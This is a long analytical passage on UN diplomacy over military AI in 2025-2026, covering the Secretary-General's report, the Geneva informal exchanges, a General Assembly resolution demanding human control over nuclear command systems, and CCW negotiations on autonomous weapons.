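UNODA invited views on 12 February 2025 and included those that arrived by 11 April. The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), has 151 pages, most of them replies. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn replies from 73 states the year before. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have more capacity to discuss autonomous weapons, or have at least thought about them more. A decade of CCW meetings would explain that, though the short deadline may also have reduced the number of replies.

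China, Israel and Russia were among the states that replied. The United States was not. Microsoft was the only company.

Governments disagreed more about how to respond to military AI than about what it might do. They thought speed was one of its main advantages, because software can analyse information and support decisions faster than human staff can, but they worried that this speed would leave people too little time to decide. Several expected AI to make attacks more accurate, help investigate civilian deaths, or check compliance with arms control agreements. Other concerns included faulty target selection, poisoned data, excessive reliance on outside suppliers, and AI in nuclear command systems.

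Many states insisted on human control at all times, and some mentioned "meaningful human control". Others replied that such terms were not well enough defined, and one view was that the phrase could hamper legitimate research or restrict military AI unduly. States had already made these arguments about autonomous weapons in the CCW, and now applied them to software that may never fire a weapon. Guterres attributed the opinions to groups such as "several States", so readers cannot tell from the summary alone which states held them.

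In his own conclusions he called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He welcomed the Assembly's statement that the law applies but thought important questions remained about how it applies. He noted that states had discussed military AI largely outside the UN and recommended "concrete steps" towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with the whole subject.

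### The second resolution and the Geneva exchanges

The Assembly took a smaller step than Guterres had recommended. In resolution 80/58 it decided to hold a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all states as well as companies, academics and civil society. It asked UNODA to write a factual summary for the First Committee's session that autumn.

The First Committee approved the text by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, although it had declined to endorse the Seoul text and later did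 the same at A Coruña. It may find the UN process more acceptable than summits led by American allies.

Bruun and colleagues think states chose Geneva for the meeting, rather than New York, where the First Committee sits, because the long debate on autonomous weapons had built up expertise there. Diplomats posted in Geneva may also be better placed to keep the discussions on military AI and autonomous weapons from duplicating each other.

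The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. They were the first such meeting ordered by the General Assembly, but UNODA had already held the 2019 workshop and the conference with South Korea.

The informal exchanges had thirteen sessions. According to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), participants had an hour on the first morning to consider questions such as what "the military domain" is and how AI safety differs from AI security. Three sessions covered the AI life cycle, from early decisions about data to the disposal of old systems. The organisers also asked how the talks on autonomous weapons could inform policy on other military AI, so the separation made between the two subjects in 2024 was already becoming hard to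 maintain.

Participants discussed systems including Maven, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many governments and civil society groups feared that such tools would speed up combat until people had no time for informed judgement, causing unnecessary deaths or unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

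A ban on AI in targeting would be much broader than a ban on autonomous weapons. It could prohibit software that marks tanks on a map, even if it also warns an officer about a hospital beside them. The voluntary pledge would be narrower, but governments would have to decide when advice becomes part of a decision. If an officer approves every name on a computer's list, a government could claim to have kept the pledge because the officer made the decision.

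Participants did not agree on any of these measures, though they largely agreed that more talks would be useful. The United States did not attend, according to Klare, so other governments could not use the meeting to ask how its officers check Maven's suggestions.

### American and Russian objections

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor. Explaining the second vote, the US delegation argued that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of creating a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That same year, the United States also switched from voting for to voting against resolutions on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues attribute that switch partly to the new administration in Washington and partly to greater international tension.

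American officials repeated the objection in 2026. At a Security Council meeting in September, the US representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology news site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that this position would help some major powers keep their superiority through monopoly. In the First Committee that autumn, the United States argued that the UN was not the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, PressAfrik reported.

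The obvious reply to the Americans is that the resolutions bind nobody and the meeting they led to had no text to negotiate. Countries that answered the Secretary-General's request also stressed that states alone should take decisions. But the American fear is plausible, because the process went from collecting views to a report and then to a meeting, and its supporters want a permanent forum next. In cybersecurity, a permanent body called the Global Mechanism similarly replaced a temporary UN working group in 2025.

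A permanent forum is still far from a regime that could regulate American forces. The United States had also asked other countries to adopt ten common measures in 2023, so at least at that time it did not object to international standards for military AI that were voluntary and that it had written itself.

Russia voted against both resolutions. Klare described its representative at the June exchanges as "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". In replies to the Secretary-General, several states opposed norms, rules and principles of responsible development or use because the concept of "responsible" AI "did not enjoy consensus". Guterres does not name these states in his summary, but their argument is consistent with Russia's votes.

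Some states complained to the Secretary-General that such initiatives ignored the views of others and could undermine more inclusive work. This worry is reasonable, since a few governments chose the word "responsible" for a summit to which they had not invited Russia, and then brought the word to the UN. In *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement, the Dutch delegation said that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands", and can do the opposite in the wrong hands. That distinction will not reassure a government that expects others to put it in the second group.

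The sponsors gave the best answer by moving the discussion to a forum every state can attend, but Russia still opposed the move. Russia does not object to UN action on technology in general. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian resolution on AI that expressly excludes military uses. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. A Russian draft on cybersecurity that autumn favoured a legally binding treaty. Russia thus seems to choose its position subject by subject, and it has resisted binding rules on the one subject where they would apply to its own AI-enabled weapons.

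### The case for a standing forum

Several states told the Secretary-General they wanted a dedicated process on military AI, such as an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join. Another view was that a new process would be inappropriate for now. Some preferred the CCW's expert group, but others pointed out that its mandate is narrow and that many countries do not belong to the convention. Other suggested venues were the Disarmament Commission, the Security Council and, for nuclear questions, the Conference on Disarmament.

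In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the June exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum on military AI and related issues. They expect two obstacles: the existing patchwork of initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to write norms together.

The strongest practical argument for a single forum is that small countries could follow it more easily. By 2026 a foreign ministry following the subject had to cover the summits, the American declaration, the CCW, the First Committee and various regional meetings. A ministry with two disarmament specialists cannot do this well, so the larger powers and their allies have more influence over the wording. A permanent forum could also keep up with the technology without having to begin again with definitions, as a three-day meeting does.

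If a new forum replaced the others and worked by consensus, as at least one reply to the Secretary-General proposed, a single state could block any decision. This is the kind of single point of failure Unal and Richard warned about. With majority voting the forum could act, but the United States could stay away, as it did in June. Supporters would then have to decide whether rules for military AI are worth having without the country that has the most advanced systems. They might be, if American allies adopted them and wanted their forces to keep working with American ones. An agreement to slow a race between major powers would be worth much less without the United States.

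At the end of the exchanges, South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider options for the Assembly's autumn session. In the First Committee that October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that humans stay in control. Pakistan reminded delegates that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets.

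### The complaint about human rights

The June discussion disappointed three participants from civil society, Chantal Joris of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and Siatitsa and Falchetta of Privacy International. They write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that delegations affirmed human rights law but rarely examined what it requires. They heard a great deal about distinction, proportionality and human control, but only passing references to privacy.

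The best example Joris and colleagues give is data. Suppose an army photographs everyone who passes through a town's checkpoints, and three years later uses the photographs to train a program that picks out suspected fighters. Humanitarian law mainly concerns any resulting attack. Human rights law also raises questions about the first photograph, including whether the army had a legal basis for taking it and whether it needed to photograph everyone. Joris and colleagues object that delegates treated such data as a neutral technical input. Melanie Sisson's summary of the 2019 workshop had the same gap.

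They also complain that companies hardly featured in the official debate, although companies supply the models, cloud computing and maintenance. Most large technology firms in the field did not take an active part.

The paper partly explains this by noting that UNODA is a disarmament office and that most of the invited speakers were specialists in humanitarian law. UNODA's agenda also asked how states could make the design of AI consistent with human rights law and what part the private sector should play, but the delegates said little about either subject.

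Joris and colleagues want states to build on the rules they already have for civilian AI. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made a similar suggestion at the meeting. This would save time, but several of their examples do not cover military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. Even the 2024 General Assembly resolution they cite against AI that violates human rights applies only to the non-military domain. Diplomats could borrow the principles, but governments would have to agree separately to apply them to their armed forces.

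The exemptions do support the paper's wider point about treating military AI separately from civilian AI. Resolution 79/239 does not cover civilian AI, and the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI deal only with non-military uses. Yet a general-purpose model sold as a civilian product can become part of a targeting system. Guterres urged states to examine this blurring of civilian and military uses in his 2025 report, but none of these UN processes is responsible for tracking a model from one use to the other.

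### UNIDIR's forum and its lexicon

In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). So the United States and Russia were helping to pay for UN research on military AI after voting against a UN meeting on it. There is little contradiction in this, because a research institute can't commit its donors to anything.

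On 22 October the centre was to launch a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Geiss called it the first and only forum of its kind in the UN system. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* describes the forum's three projects: a framework for responsible behaviour by industry, work on the misuse of AI by armed groups, and an "AI security lexicon".

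The industry framework will consist of voluntary guidelines that follow international law and protect human rights, so it may address part of the complaint from June. Geiss justified the framework by arguing that companies' design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate lawfully. He also warned that armed groups were already using AI to plan and carry out operations.

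The lexicon is meant to clarify terms such as autonomy, safety and security. Participants in the 2019 workshop had asked industry, governments and diplomats to develop common terms, and seven years later delegates in Geneva were still discussing what the basic words meant. Some of the confusion is accidental. Engineers usually use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm by mistake, and "security" to mean that an attacker cannot tamper with it. A diplomat may take "security" to refer to relations between states. Translation makes this worse, because Russian, Chinese and Spanish normally use one word for both safety and security. A good lexicon could clear up such misunderstandings fairly easily.

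"Autonomy" will be harder to define because governments disagree about both what the word means and which weapons a definition should cover. UNIDIR can publish its lexicon without anyone's consent, but negotiators do not have to use it.

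## The 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the danger of using AI in those systems. Nine states voted against the resolution and 44 abstained, whereas only five voted against the Geneva exchanges on military AI, which the Assembly agreed to hold the same day. No state with nuclear weapons supported the resolution, although several had already promised that humans would decide whether to use their nuclear weapons.

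### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the satellites, radars, computers, radio links, command posts and people through which a government watches for an attack and directs its nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands among NC3's functions.

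AI could be used at any stage of nuclear command. A model could help a satellite distinguish the heat of a rocket from that of a forest fire. Another could combine satellite and radar readings to estimate the probability of an attack. While officers plan a response, a language model could compare their options and predict the enemy's reaction. Once a leader has decided, software could route the order around damaged radio links. At the last stage, a government could, in theory, let a machine launch the missiles.

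These uses carry different risks, from an order delayed by a failed message-routing program to one caused by a failed warning program. Mennesson and Harjani add that scarce data and data poisoning, both discussed in the 2019 workshop's proceedings, are also problems for AI in nuclear command.

### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico began consultations in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as original sponsors of draft A/C.1/80/L.56, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October and told the First Committee that the draft created no new body and had no budgetary cost, according to the United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

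The adopted text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand applies to all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it also covers older automation that follows fixed rules.

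In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It invites them to tell other forums how they put this into practice, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, so outsiders would have no means of checking compliance. "Nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so a strict reading excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

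In the third paragraph, the Assembly stressed the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. In the fourth, it put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for a non-binding resolution. In its first resolution on military AI, a year earlier, the Assembly had mostly encouraged states to act.

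### The vote and the earlier promises

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as voting against. Mennesson and Harjani report that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore opposed the resolution, and none voted for it.

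On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom had a similar policy. After the First Committee voted on 31 October 2025, France repeated the commitment to human control on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). The United States had therefore kept its position after the change of administration that January. India also stated that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

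The promises and the resolution differ in how much of the command system they cover.

| Statement | What humans must control | Does it cover a warning produced by AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| France, United Kingdom and United States, 2025 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | Yes, if the warning is critical to the decision |
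| India, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| General Assembly, first paragraph | Command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include early warning |

The Assembly noted the American-Chinese and Franco-British promises in the resolution's preamble. Those four governments seemed to have little to lose by voting for a text that credited them for what they had already said.

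### Wording, forum or authority

The only reason France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave for their vote was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They were right about the text, which mainly cites benefits for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has kept its commitments, and does not mention more reliable early warning as a potential benefit.

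But Australia made much the same complaint and voted in favour. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained. It thought AI could improve nuclear command systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. The omission of AI's benefits seems a good reason to abstain but a weak reason to vote against the resolution.

Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but objected to some of its wording. The Assembly and its committee each held a separate vote on a preambular paragraph about AI's technical weaknesses. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph in committee because it seemed to confuse AI's own faults with general digital risks such as intrusion, and might overstate the danger of AI errors directly causing nuclear incidents.

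The wording may have a more serious problem, which the three Western powers did not mention. They have promised human involvement in critical actions, but the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire systems. A communications network may reroute messages in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each change. "Oversight" could reasonably mean that engineers monitor the network and can switch the software off, but a cautious government lawyer might not want to rely on that reading.

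Russia objected to the forum because it wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of strategic stability. It also considered the resolution premature because states had no shared definition of AI or human control. It did not add a promise of its own about human control. The point about definitions is fair, but it also supports the Assembly's request that states develop common understandings. Nuclear-armed states could probably exchange more detail in private than in front of 193 delegations, but countries that would suffer from an accidental nuclear war would then have no say.

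Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan thought the text too narrow because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems. Pakistan also complained that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and what they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other recognised nuclear powers, but China's objection to a Japanese resolution at the same session may be a better clue to its reasoning. China insisted then that states should adopt transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own circumstances, so it probably disliked being urged to publish its policy on nuclear command.

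None of these governments argued openly that the Assembly should make no demands about their nuclear forces, but Mennesson and Harjani infer a similar position from the votes. They think that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent such expectations.

The negotiations lend some support to that view. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the draft more balanced. If these concessions did not win a single nuclear-armed state's vote, the remaining wording was probably not the main obstacle.

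The nuclear powers do not reject all of the Assembly's work on nuclear weapons, however. In the same session the United Kingdom backed the resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests, and France supported a group of experts on verifying disarmament. Those texts concerned tests that both countries had already given up and disarmament that had yet to happen, while Mexico's text concerned how they run their forces now. Most plausibly, the Western nuclear powers are willing to promise human control but do not want the Assembly to turn that promise into a demand, which later resolutions could make stricter.

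This explanation does not cover every vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi or the Central African Republic among the states that explained their votes. The last three have no nuclear weapons.

### A human decision on a machine's warning

A leader could order a launch because a machine has reported an attack that is not happening. This is more likely than a machine launching missiles by itself, an idea no government defended in these debates. Because the leader makes the decision, such a launch would be consistent with both the promise that Biden and Xi made and the Assembly's request that AI should not "autonomously initiate" a decision.

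Suppose a missile will land in 15 minutes. Satellites take one minute to detect it, officers take four minutes to check the alarm and reach the president, and the president's order must go out at least four minutes before impact. That leaves the president six minutes to decide. If an AI model does most of the checking and cuts the officers' part to one minute, the president has nine.

This could be an improvement. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a diplomat at Mexico's UN mission, acknowledged in November 2026 that AI might identify threats faster and more accurately. But he also warned that its speed could shorten the time for decisions and reduce human deliberation. In the example, the president gains three minutes that the people best able to find a mistake would have used to check the alarm. The president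 may be better off with six minutes and an alarm that an experienced officer has questioned than with nine minutes and an unexamined one.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer who disbelieved the Soviet false alarm of 1983, worked at this earlier stage. He assessed warnings and had no authority to order a nuclear attack, so a promise covering only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software.

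The Assembly recognized this problem in the preamble, expressing concern about "shortened action and response windows" and distorted decisions. It also mentioned automation bias, but described it as affecting "training data and algorithmic design", whereas the usual concern is about the person who reads the result.

The operative paragraphs do much less to address the problem. If early warning counts as part of nuclear command, as it normally does, the demand for control and oversight applies to it. But the Assembly did not specify how much time or information a leader should have, or whether anyone must check a model's conclusion. Switzerland complained that the text did not account for what is special about human control of nuclear weapons. Iran, explaining its vote in favour, spoke of "meaningful human control", a phrase that raises questions about time and information but does not appear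 in the resolution.

The French, British and American commitment covers the warning stage more directly, because it applies to actions critical to "informing" a decision. All three states voted against the resolution, though their own commitment is clearer on this point. It is still vague, since a government could describe an officer who watches the model's output on a screen as "involved".

A demand aimed at false warnings would need to be more specific. Governments could require an officer to assess the satellite and radar readings before seeing the model's conclusion, or require confirmation from a second system that does not use the same model. They could also plan to wait until the first warhead lands and rely on submarines to retaliate. Waiting would give leaders the most time, but it would change nuclear strategy as well as the use of AI. States that refused Mexico's milder text would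 be unlikely to accept such a demand from the Assembly.

### Mexico's initiative in 2026

Mexico was still promoting the idea a year later. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described a Mexican-led initiative to ensure that humans, never AI, decide whether to use weapons of mass destruction. These also include chemical and biological weapons, which the 2025 resolution does not cover. Velasco did not mention a new vote.

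The Assembly had referred the subject to treaty meetings, which produced mixed results. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place for the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on common understandings, but Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the conference ended in May 2026 without consensus.

On 4 December, the 75 parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons agreed on a declaration. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and explicitly warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command, control and communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

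## The attempt to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2021 to 2026

Mexico, which led the nuclear resolution, was also one of seven states that proposed in November 2026 to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. By then, CCW members had discussed the weapons for more than twelve years. They had endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, but those left open whether the weapons needed new law. Members put off that question at the review conferences in 2021 and 2026.

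### From the 2021 conference to a new mandate

Forty states wanted new international law on autonomous weapons when the Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva in December 2021. China was among them, though it wanted to restrict only the use of the weapons. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping the conference from opening negotiations.

The United States proposed instead that members spend two years considering a code of conduct, a remedy the Advisory Board had mentioned in 2013. The American delegation argued that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Few states supported the idea. Members gave the expert group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.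 Switzerland, speaking for Germany too, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change.

In November 2023 the members agreed on a more definite task for the group, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" over the next three years (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same document as those that opposed one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings.

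### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

By then, most supporters of new law had settled on what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the others. Governments can accept this more easily than a ban on the whole class, because a navy could keep its Phalanx guns and follow rules on when to switch them on. Campaigners have adopted it too. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots now wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

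Supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree about which weapons it should ban. A ban on only those weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law would largely repeat existing law. The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and all those that target people, for reasons given in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A machine that attacks soldiers has to recognise when one of them is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the risk of error would not be significant. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

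For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, whose role is unlikely to change quickly. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a machine might identify it as a target then and strike after the soldiers had left and schoolchildren had boarded.

The ICRC's proposals would prohibit some attacks that are now lawful, which is a real loss to an army. Under existing law, a commander might be able to justify using a munition that attacks anyone carrying a rifle if the target is a trench that civilians left months ago. The ICRC would prohibit the munition even there, because armies will not confine it to such trenches and nobody can rely on it to detect a white flag.

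### The Secretary-General's deadline and the Assembly's votes

Guterres wanted governments to move faster. In July 2023 he recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC.

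The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the countries that voted against it. The resolution led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended and discussed policing as well as war, and countries outside the CCW could take part on equal terms.

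Austria and twenty other states sponsored the next text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions, voted against it. In October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5 to approve a call to negotiate an instrument. The majorities are large, but a government can vote for a non-binding call without deciding which of its own weapons it would give up.

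### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the rolling text

In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It also counts if it only injures people or damages objects, so the term no longer covers only lethal weapons.

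Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's purpose or main function, but the group did not accept this. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, In den Bosch stated for the record that only capability matters, according to a United Nations transcript. A sentry gun like South Korea's SGR-1, which normally waits for a soldier's approval but reportedly can fire without it, would therefore be an autonomous weapon, as would Phalanx and the radar-hunting Harpy. The word "emerging" in the 2013 mandate had let governments say that the talks did not cover existing weapons. The 2026 definition makes that much harder to argue, although the members may still agree to exclude certain types later.

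Delegates also asked about an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves. The exception therefore applies if officers find a column of six tanks and fire missiles that divide the tanks among themselves. The definition covers the same missiles if officers send them to look for any tanks in a district, because the missiles would then select the targets. If governments follow this explanation, it closes the loophole that UNIDIR had found in the American definition.

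Software that recommends targets to an officer remains outside the definition, however little time the officer has to check them.

### Human judgement and control

The prohibitions in the December text stay close to existing law. They forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with humanitarian law, and any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

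The practical rules are more original. States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should be able to switch the weapon off in time or make it disable itself. The weapon should not change the main terms of its mission, for example through machine learning during the operation, without human intervention. A person must assess the legal obligations.

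Under these rules, a commander who wanted to destroy artillery could send a munition over 25 square kilometres of farmland for two hours with permission for three attacks, and no one would have to approve each one. Article 36 had wanted control over individual attacks, but this text allows one human decision to cover several. The limits still matter in practice, because a commander can find out much more about a few farms over two hours than about a whole province over a day.

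Other rules cover testing in realistic conditions, legal reviews, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias. Most use the word "should".

### The final changes

The ICRC thought the July 2026 draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations, but regretted that it did not prohibit weapons aimed at people and no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature. The draft was cut further during the group's final week.

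In the December version, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The members had postponed the question of legal status so that they could discuss the content freely, but some delegations would not accept "shall" because treaties use it. In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he deleted the whole paragraph, leaving it for possible future negotiations, because he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

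Other changes were subtler. In den Bosch decided that states could ensure that people were able to understand a weapon's limits, but not that they actually understood them. Both he and Türkiye also described the final requirement as one of "control and human judgment", a word order in which "human" need not apply to "control". The United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

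In den Bosch "stopped the clock" on the last evening, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though delegates were still there in the early hours of the 5th. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch described the result as "significantly watered down". Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

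Still, the members had agreed on a definition for the first time, though they disagreed about whether it should lead to a treaty. Austria wanted the report to become the basis of one. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and added that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new bans or restrictions. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Reuters reported that the United States also prefers national guidelines to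 binding international rules.

Their argument is convincing for the worst weapons. An army that releases drones unable to distinguish a barracks from a hospital already breaks the law, so a treaty would add little except emphasis. The argument is less convincing when careful lawyers can disagree. After reviewing the munition that attacks anyone carrying a rifle, one army might approve it for empty trenches while another rejects it because it cannot recognise surrender. Neither has to publish its reasons. This is a fair example of what Austria meant when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

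A voluntary standard could also bring the two armies together, as the United States argued in 2021. It would be quicker to write than a treaty, and governments could revise it more easily as the technology changed. But it would probably be easier to abandon in a war, when a commander wants to use the weapon and believes the enemy is already doing so. States also break treaties, but they then have to deny the breach or defend their conduct as lawful, and other parties have legal grounds to complain.

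Opponents of binding rules also worry about innovation. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Türkiye asked the group to record that nothing in its report limits legitimate research or obliges companies to share source code or training data.

Most of the draft rules would affect only how armies use weapons, but the rule about learning during a mission would also affect research. Engineers might want a drone that can discover in flight that the enemy has disguised its rocket launchers as fuel lorries, and start attacking them. Under the December text, a person would have to approve that change. The army would lose time and perhaps some targets, but it would avoid destroying every fuel lorry in the area if the drone had drawn the wrong conclusion.

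Of the three main arguments that supporters of a treaty make, the ICRC stresses unpredictability most. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. Existing law forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, so the argument supports new rules only if armies need more precise limits to apply that law. The rolling text's limits on time, area and number of attacks suggest that armies do need them.

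Those limits would also help with accountability. States agree that humans remain responsible, but an investigator needs a standard for judging the officer who launched the weapon. If the rules allow a two-hour search and the officer ordered a twelve-hour one, the officer's fault is fairly clear. Without such a rule, the investigator has to decide what a reasonable commander would have foreseen about a machine that few people understand.

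The argument about pace is more ambiguous. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited (bdnews24, 2026). Once armies have bought such weapons in large numbers, their governments have more to lose from a ban. But fast progress also makes detailed rules go out of date, and a bad definition in a treaty is hard to correct. The group's decision to define the weapons by what they can do, whatever technology they use, is a sensible answer to that problem.

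### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention had procedural problems before the conference met. Its members skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They had wanted the Non-Aligned Movement to provide the president of the 2026 conference, but the movement had no candidate. The Western group of states was invited to nominate someone instead, and in June 2026 it chose Julien Thöni, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador.

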